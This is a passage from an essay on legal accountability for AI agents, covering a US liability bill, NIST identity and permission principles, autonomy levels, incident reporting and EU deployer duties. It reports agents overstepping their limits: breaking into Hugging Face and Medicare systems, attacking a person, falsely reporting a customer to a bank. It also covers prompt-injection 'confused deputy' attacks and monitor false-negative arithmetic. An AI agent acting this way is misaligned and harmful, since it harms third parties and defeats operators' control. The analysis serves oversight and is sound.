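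The bill would make liability depend on what operators and developers knew and how they prepared, rather than on whether someone meant to break in. It would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences. It couldn't be used to punish anyone for the July break-in, because the US Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws.

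One objection is that companies won't know what the law requires, because there are few settled standards for agent safeguards. Uncertainty that is tolerable when the penalty is damages becomes more troubling when it is prison. The Ninth Circuit cited the need to give defendants notice as a reason to read the CFAA cautiously, and courts might do the same with this bill.

At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were more concerned about competition with China. Roll Call reports that Senator Joni Ernst wanted to avoid falling behind and that Senator Rick Scott stressed the need to stay competitive. Donald Trump has repeatedly argued that new restrictions could hold back American technology.

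Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws in some cases because lawmakers wrote them with human perpetrators in mind. He recommended strict liability for AI developers, and thought existing consumer protection and tort law could support civil claims. Strict liability would avoid arguments about what a developer had reason to know. But it is a poor basis for prison sentences, because a developer that had done everything right could still be guilty.

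The sponsors reply that liability will make companies careful. Hawley argues that an agent is a product, so whoever makes it recklessly should be held responsible for serious harm, such as crashing a hospital's emergency room. According to MeriTalk, he also said companies shouldn't be able to call their products potentially out of control and still avoid responsibility for them. Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to face prison if they don't develop the technology responsibly. The threat of prison responds to the worry that a large company will treat a fine as a business expense. But a prosecutor would still have to show what a particular executive did or knew, and a chief executive may be several layers of management away from the engineer who saw the warning.

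Hawley's argument applies especially well to companies that publish warnings about their own agents, because a warning is good evidence that the company was aware of the risk. This could discourage companies from looking for problems or disclosing them. The "reason to know" test reduces that temptation for developers, since they could be liable for what they ought to have discovered. If operators are liable only for recklessness, they would still benefit from not looking, unless their avoidance was deliberate enough to count as wilful blindness.

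### Reading human fault from the machine

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts look for evidence of human fault in how an AI system works. After a system causes harm, a court would examine three of its traits. Its goal-directedness would stand in for intent, its ability to predict for foresight, and its safety architecture would show the standard of care. A causal diagram would then connect the system to its developers, deployers and users, so that the court could divide the fault among them. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction, and they don't want AI systems to become legal persons.

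In one example of the problem, a user asks an agent, CreatorBot, for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's request was lawful and too general to show that he knew about the copying. He may also have been unable to supervise it. The developer can argue that CreatorBot is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

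Safety architecture is the most convincing of the three traits. If CreatorBot can create unlimited agents with no check on what they copy, somebody chose to build or run it that way, and a court can ask why. Courts already ask similar questions in negligence cases, but a systematic method could help them when the evidence is technical.

Goal-directedness is a much weaker guide to intent. OpenAI's agents pursued their goal at Hugging Face with great persistence, but OpenAI did not want them there. An agent's persistence may reveal something about how its developer trained it, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted a particular break-in. Under the present CFAA, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone did, beyond reasonable doubt.

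The agent's ability to predict has a similar weakness. Suppose CreatorBot writes in its log that the material is copyrighted and that copying it may be illegal. That entry is strong evidence against a user who read it and let the agent continue. If no human read the entry, it is evidence that someone could have known, which may be enough for negligence but not for knowledge.

Mukherjee and Chang draw on corporate criminal liability and the innocent-agent doctrine, but their five case studies cover a car collision, housing, hiring, policing and price-fixing, not hacking. Their proposal seems more useful for dividing liability among careless parties than for proving a crime that requires intent.

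### Agents that hire people

An AI agent with a credit card can also pay people to do things it can't do itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes RentAHuman, a website where agents post jobs for people. One listing in February 2026 asked for someone to meet a man called David outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. It is unclear how the site works, and some users call it a scam, so it is better evidence that agents can hire people than that they commonly do.

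The same kind of arrangement could be used in a crime. Suppose an agent hires one person to photograph the back door of a warehouse, another to rent a van, and a third to collect some boxes. Each job looks ordinary, and none of the three knows about the others.

If a human had planned this, innocent agency would make him guilty of the theft, and the three helpers would probably be innocent. If an AI agent planned it, nobody is guilty under the doctrine unless the operator wanted the theft. British law on accessories has the same limitation. A person can be guilty of a crime for encouraging it even slightly. In one case, the court said that replying "oh goody" to a man who says he plans to kill your wife would be enough. But an accessory must also intend to assist or encourage the crime.

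The paper illustrates this with the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot called Sarai that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It answered that this was "very wise". Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he went ahead. A human friend who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the chatbot couldn't be. The judge did not consider whether the company behind it was liable.

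The paper sets out three scenarios: an operator gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime, an anonymous operator's intent is unknown, or an operator tells a team of agents to commit a crime and they hire people to help. The paper identifies a responsibility gap in all three, but only the first would still have one if all the facts were known. In the second, the difficulty is finding out who the operator is and what he wanted. In the third, the operator is guilty under ordinary rules, but the chain of agents and hired helpers may make it very hard for the police to trace the crime to him.

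Its proposed reforms include an offence of knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards. This is promising because it targets a deliberate act, which logs may record. The offence wouldn't cover an operator who left the safeguards alone and was merely unlucky, which seems right for a crime.

The paper also suggests strict liability for operators and hired helpers where a risk is common knowledge, but this is harder to defend for helpers than for operators. The man who collects the boxes knows less than anyone about what the agent is doing, and he may not know that an AI hired him. Punishing him without proof of a guilty mind would be harsher than how he would be treated if a human criminal had deceived him. It would be fairer to judge him on what he noticed. If the boxes were behind a broken door at two in the morning and he took the money anyway, existing rules on recklessness and wilful blindness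 could cover much of what he did.

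## What makes an operator able to answer for an agent?

A shop can name its manager as the person accountable for its refund agent without giving her any way of knowing what the agent does. If the agent accuses a customer of fraud, the manager can apologise and perhaps lose her job, but she can't explain the accusation or prevent the next one. She would be blamed mostly because she was closest to the failure, as the control-room staff at Three Mile Island were.

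Before he co-wrote the paper on four responsibility gaps, Filippo Santoni de Sio worked out with Jeroen van den Hoven what more a person needs. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people demanded "meaningful human control" without saying exactly what it was. It proposes two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or running the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. Failing to read the manual therefore doesn't excuse her.

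### Tracking and tracing at the shop

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the agent. Tracking depends on whether the agent's behaviour would change if the reasons changed. The shop has good reason to pay a customer whose lamp never arrived, and good reason to ask questions if the courier has her signature. An agent that pays in the first case and asks in the second is tracking those reasons, even when no one is watching. When it emails the bank, it fails to respond to another reason, the serious harm a false report could do her. The shop can test for tracking by changing one fact at a time in old complaints and checking whether the agent's decision changes when it should.

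Tracking requires an agent to respond to moral reasons, not just obey its operator. If the shop wanted to deny refunds it owed, an agent that denied them would respond to the shop's wishes but not to the moral reasons against denying them. The operator-intent account has no such requirement, since it depends only on what the operator wanted.

Tracing can fail even when the people involved together know everything they need to. Suppose the manager knows that customers will hold her responsible, but believes the agent can email only customers. The contractor who connected the email account knows the agent can email anyone, but has never considered that he might have to answer for what it sends. If neither could easily have learned what the other knew, nobody meets the condition, though a ten-minute conversation between them would fix this.

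It is less clear how much understanding tracing requires. Nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a language model produced a particular output, so requiring a full explanation would rule out every agent. A more reasonable standard is that the manager knows what the agent can do with its tools and roughly how often it goes wrong. She also needs to know that success at hard tasks doesn't guarantee success at easy ones. A technology trade body calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

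### Identity and permissions

NIST, the US standards institute, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies how to approach agent identity. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

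If the refund agent logs in with the manager's own password, every refund and email appears in the shop's records as hers. If she then blames the agent for a theft from the till, no one can tell from the records whether she is telling the truth. The remedy is to give the agent its own identity and link it to the person who launched it. Outsiders such as the bank could then also find out whom to ask about the email.

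An identity helps only if somebody checks it. The concept paper focuses first on agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is still anonymous, and that agent would fall outside the first phase.

Permissions deal with a failure of tracking. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. The refund agent might be allowed to look up the order in question, refund up to its price, and email the customer who bought it. An email to her bank would then fail, even if the model did not flag it as a mistake.

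Many operators give agents much broader access than they need, often through a static token, a digital pass that works for whoever holds it. NIST says that organisations can already use passes that work only with a particular service, so an operator can't easily claim that the technology wasn't available. But a newer system doesn't narrow access by itself, since somebody still has to decide what the agent needs.

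Deciding how much access an agent needs can be hard. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". People often use an agent because they don't know the steps in advance. Refunds are regular enough for tight limits, but an agent researching medical spending may need to visit websites that nobody thought of. Its operator would have to choose between a list of allowed sites that is too short and access that is too broad.

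In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented ten principles that draw on the responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. In the shop, the model could propose any email, and a fixed rule outside the model would determine whether it was sent.

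Stopping some attacks takes several of these measures at once. In a "confused deputy" attack, someone without access tricks a program that has access into using it for them. The man who hid a request for the last ten customers' details in his refund email was attempting this. If the agent could read only his orders while handling his email, the hidden request wouldn't get him other customers' details. That limit requires narrow permissions, a record of whose request the agent is handling, and an access rule that the model can't override.

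NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans a practical guide. For now, a shop that wanted to follow all ten principles would have to fill some gaps itself.

### Records, approval and notice

To explain what happened, the manager needs records of what the agent read, what it did and which version of the model it used. Without the version, she can't tell whether an update changed the agent's behaviour. Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their "intent", though such logs wouldn't make the model's stated reasons reliable.

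Requiring a person to approve an agent's serious steps lets that person supply a reason the agent missed, but only if they have time to think. A shop clerk who had to approve 900 emails in an eight-hour day would have 32 seconds for each, even if he took no breaks. If the shop asked him to approve only emails to people other than the customer who had written in, he might see nine a day. He could then spend ten minutes on each and finish in an hour and a half.

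The other measures mostly help the operator. A duty to report incidents helps everyone else, because customers can't protect themselves from a leak they haven't heard about, and other operators can't learn from it. In October, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though companies that merely use such agents may find them useful too. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, reports that the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies now have to call AI.)

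The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies can be implicit, so the shop couldn't dismiss the email to the bank just because it had no written rule against contacting banks. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. A theft of customer data through prompt injection therefore wouldn't count, although the customers would need to hear about it just as urgently.

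The guidance also covers near-misses. If the refund agent tries to email a bank and its permissions stop it, nobody gets hurt, but the manager can learn something important about her agent from the attempt. She may not learn it if the software discards the blocked email.

The practices are voluntary, so they wouldn't have forced OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in any sooner. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Andy Kim warned that voluntary measures are not enough to protect critical infrastructure (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

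Even when a company must report an incident, it is describing its own failure. As far as Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face break-in had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that the proposal is modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The body would open investigations only after clear triggers, and some confidential information would have legal protection. These limits partly address the obvious objection from companies.

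### Five roles for the user

How much a person can answer for also depends on how much the agent leaves her to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as how much an agent's designers intend it to work without involving its user. Autonomy is therefore a design choice, and a developer can build a very capable agent that asks its user before every step.

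The essay distinguishes five levels by the user's role. It uses "operator" only for the user at the lowest level, who steers throughout, rather than for anyone who sets an agent to work. The essay doesn't say what the user should answer for, so the last column is inferred from what she can see and change at each level.

| Level | User's role | What she does about a refund | What she can honestly answer for |
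|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Decides what to do and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of the order | The decision and her reasons for it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work, sees the agent's progress and can take over at any time | Her own part, and anything she saw the agent do and left alone |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but can't take over | The advice she gave and the plan she accepted |
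| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a serious action | What she approved, if she had enough time and information to judge it |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch everything off | Deciding to run the agent, and how quickly she noticed trouble and stopped it |

If she also set the agent up, she answers for its task and permissions at every level. At level 5, she can answer for little else. For example, she can't say why the agent refused a particular refund unless the reason is in the records.

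The essay recommends level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, but it raises two problems. Bored users may approve things without thinking, and an agent may not reliably identify which actions are serious enough to need approval. If the refund agent classifies reporting a customer as routine, it won't request approval. The shop should therefore write the list of actions that need approval and enforce it outside the model.

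At level 5, the only control is an emergency off-switch, which is useless if nobody is watching the agent. According to the essay, careful development of such agents may be justified in a closed environment that keeps their actions from affecting the outside world, which is the kind of environment OpenAI thought it had in July.

The level alone doesn't show how dangerous an agent is. In the essay's example, an agent that can use only a calculator could run unsupervised in the background without much risk. A shop could also choose different levels for different actions, letting its agent look up orders on its own but having only people make reports to a bank.

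The essay proposes that an outside body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which each may operate. A certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. The certificate would give the shop something closer to the manual that Matthias's operator had. But the proposed test adds human help in stages until the agent succeeds, so it measures how much help the agent needs. By itself, it wouldn't show whether the agent accepts a refusal or tries to get around it.

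### When nobody can follow every step

Chris Painter, the president of METR and a witness at the Senate hearing in September, said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed from AI systems. Krishnan reports that Painter warned that agents work so fast and at such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

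A person would need about 1,167 hours, or 146 eight-hour days, to read the agents' 70,000 messages from the Hugging Face incident at one minute each.

Automated monitoring reduces the work without removing the need for judgement. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

Harmful actions flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

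Harmless actions flagged: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

A person now has to check 1,089 actions instead of 100,000. But only about one in twelve of the flagged actions is harmful, so she may start dismissing the flags, and she never sees ten other harmful actions because they weren't flagged.

One response is to restrict autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, argues against building agents that can write and run their own code without human limits, because the risks to people grow as they hand over more control to a system. This fits well with tracing. If nobody can understand what an agent might do, nobody can answer for it, which is a good reason not to run it.

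The drawback is that some agents are useful because they don't wait for people. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also points out that a user's involvement can make the result worse when the task is too complex for her to follow. And a ban on level 5 could produce level 4 agents whose users click "approve" all day. The essay similarly notes that an agent that needs only one simple approval to start earning money on its own has much the same risks as one that needs none.

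The other response is to hold operators to account for how they set up and monitor an agent, without expecting them to account for everything it does. At the October panel that Keith reported, the Hugging Face incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had adequately isolated its training environment, monitored the agents' behaviour, and acted quickly enough once it knew. OpenAI could answer these questions without having read 70,000 messages at the time.

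This approach also limits how far anyone can use Painter's warning as an excuse. A delivery company with 500 drivers and one supervisor can't defend itself by saying that one person can't supervise that many, because it chose those numbers. Similarly, an operator chooses how many agents to run and what they can do unsupervised. The weakness of this approach is that setup and monitoring can turn into paperwork, where the operator fills in a form for every risk but nobody reads the alerts.

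Holding the shop accountable for how it sets up and monitors its refund agent seems sufficient, because the shop can reverse most mistakes and prevent the rest by limiting what the agent can do. The case for restricting an agent is much stronger when it could do serious harm that nobody can undo, since good records would only help explain the harm afterwards.

### Who promised what

If an operator answers for the setup, someone has to decide which parts of it were hers. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Mark Burgess proposes a method based on promise theory, which he developed to describe how independent pieces of software cooperate. In this theory, an "agent" is anything that acts independently, such as a person or a program. A promise is any signal of what an agent intends to do, so even a door handle counts as promising to open a door. The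 basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about itself.

From this Burgess derives the Downstream Principle, which gives the final choice to whoever receives something. When one person throws a ball to another, the catcher decides whether to catch it. Applied to an AI agent, the principle divides responsibility like this:

- The language model is responsible for accepting a prompt and responding to it.
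- The agent software is responsible for accepting the model's reply and acting on it, however bad the reply is.
- The tools are responsible for the access they allow.
- The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent.

"The model did it" is a weak excuse, because whoever wrote or configured the agent software could have added a check.

The method works less well when a harm has several causes. Suppose the order system gives the refund agent another customer's history. The model wrongly labels the woman with the missing lamp a fraudster and drafts a report. The agent software doesn't check recipients, the email service sends the report to her bank, and the bank freezes her account without asking her anything.

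On Burgess's account, the agent software should have rejected both the false history and the bad draft. The principle treats these failures alike, even though the software could easily have checked the recipient but may have had no way of knowing that the history was false. The bank is also downstream of the email and chose to believe it, so following the principle strictly would put much of the responsibility on the bank. The bank deserves some of it, but the shop is still responsible for its own carelessness.

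Burgess accepts that there will often be no single culprit, and that a compromise between several parties is more likely. He also allows that evidence of negligence could shift the balance of blame. In a case like this one, that evidence would largely determine who is blamed, so the court would again have to ask what each party could reasonably have done.

His idea may be more helpful before anything goes wrong. The shop could ask each supplier what it promises its part will do. The order system's supplier might promise that the system will return the right customer's history, and the email supplier might promise to deliver whatever its service receives. The manager would then see that nobody had promised to check the recipient. She could add that check herself or ask the company that wrote the agent software to add it.

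### What the EU asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act makes some of these measures legal duties. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer", which is close to an operator. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. They must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as they control those logs.

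Like tracing, the oversight rule requires a particular person who understands the system, and it also gives that person the authority to act on what they know. The rule on logs is weaker. Someone who discovers a year later why an agent turned her down may find that the employer has deleted the evidence. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the employer may never have controlled the logs.

These duties would probably not apply to the refund agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but the entry on creditworthiness exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. This exemption is awkward because a false accusation of fraud can do as much damage as a bad credit score.

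An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until the earlier date, the Act doesn't require an employer whose agent rejects job applicants to keep the logs that might explain why, though data protection law may already entitle an applicant to some explanation.
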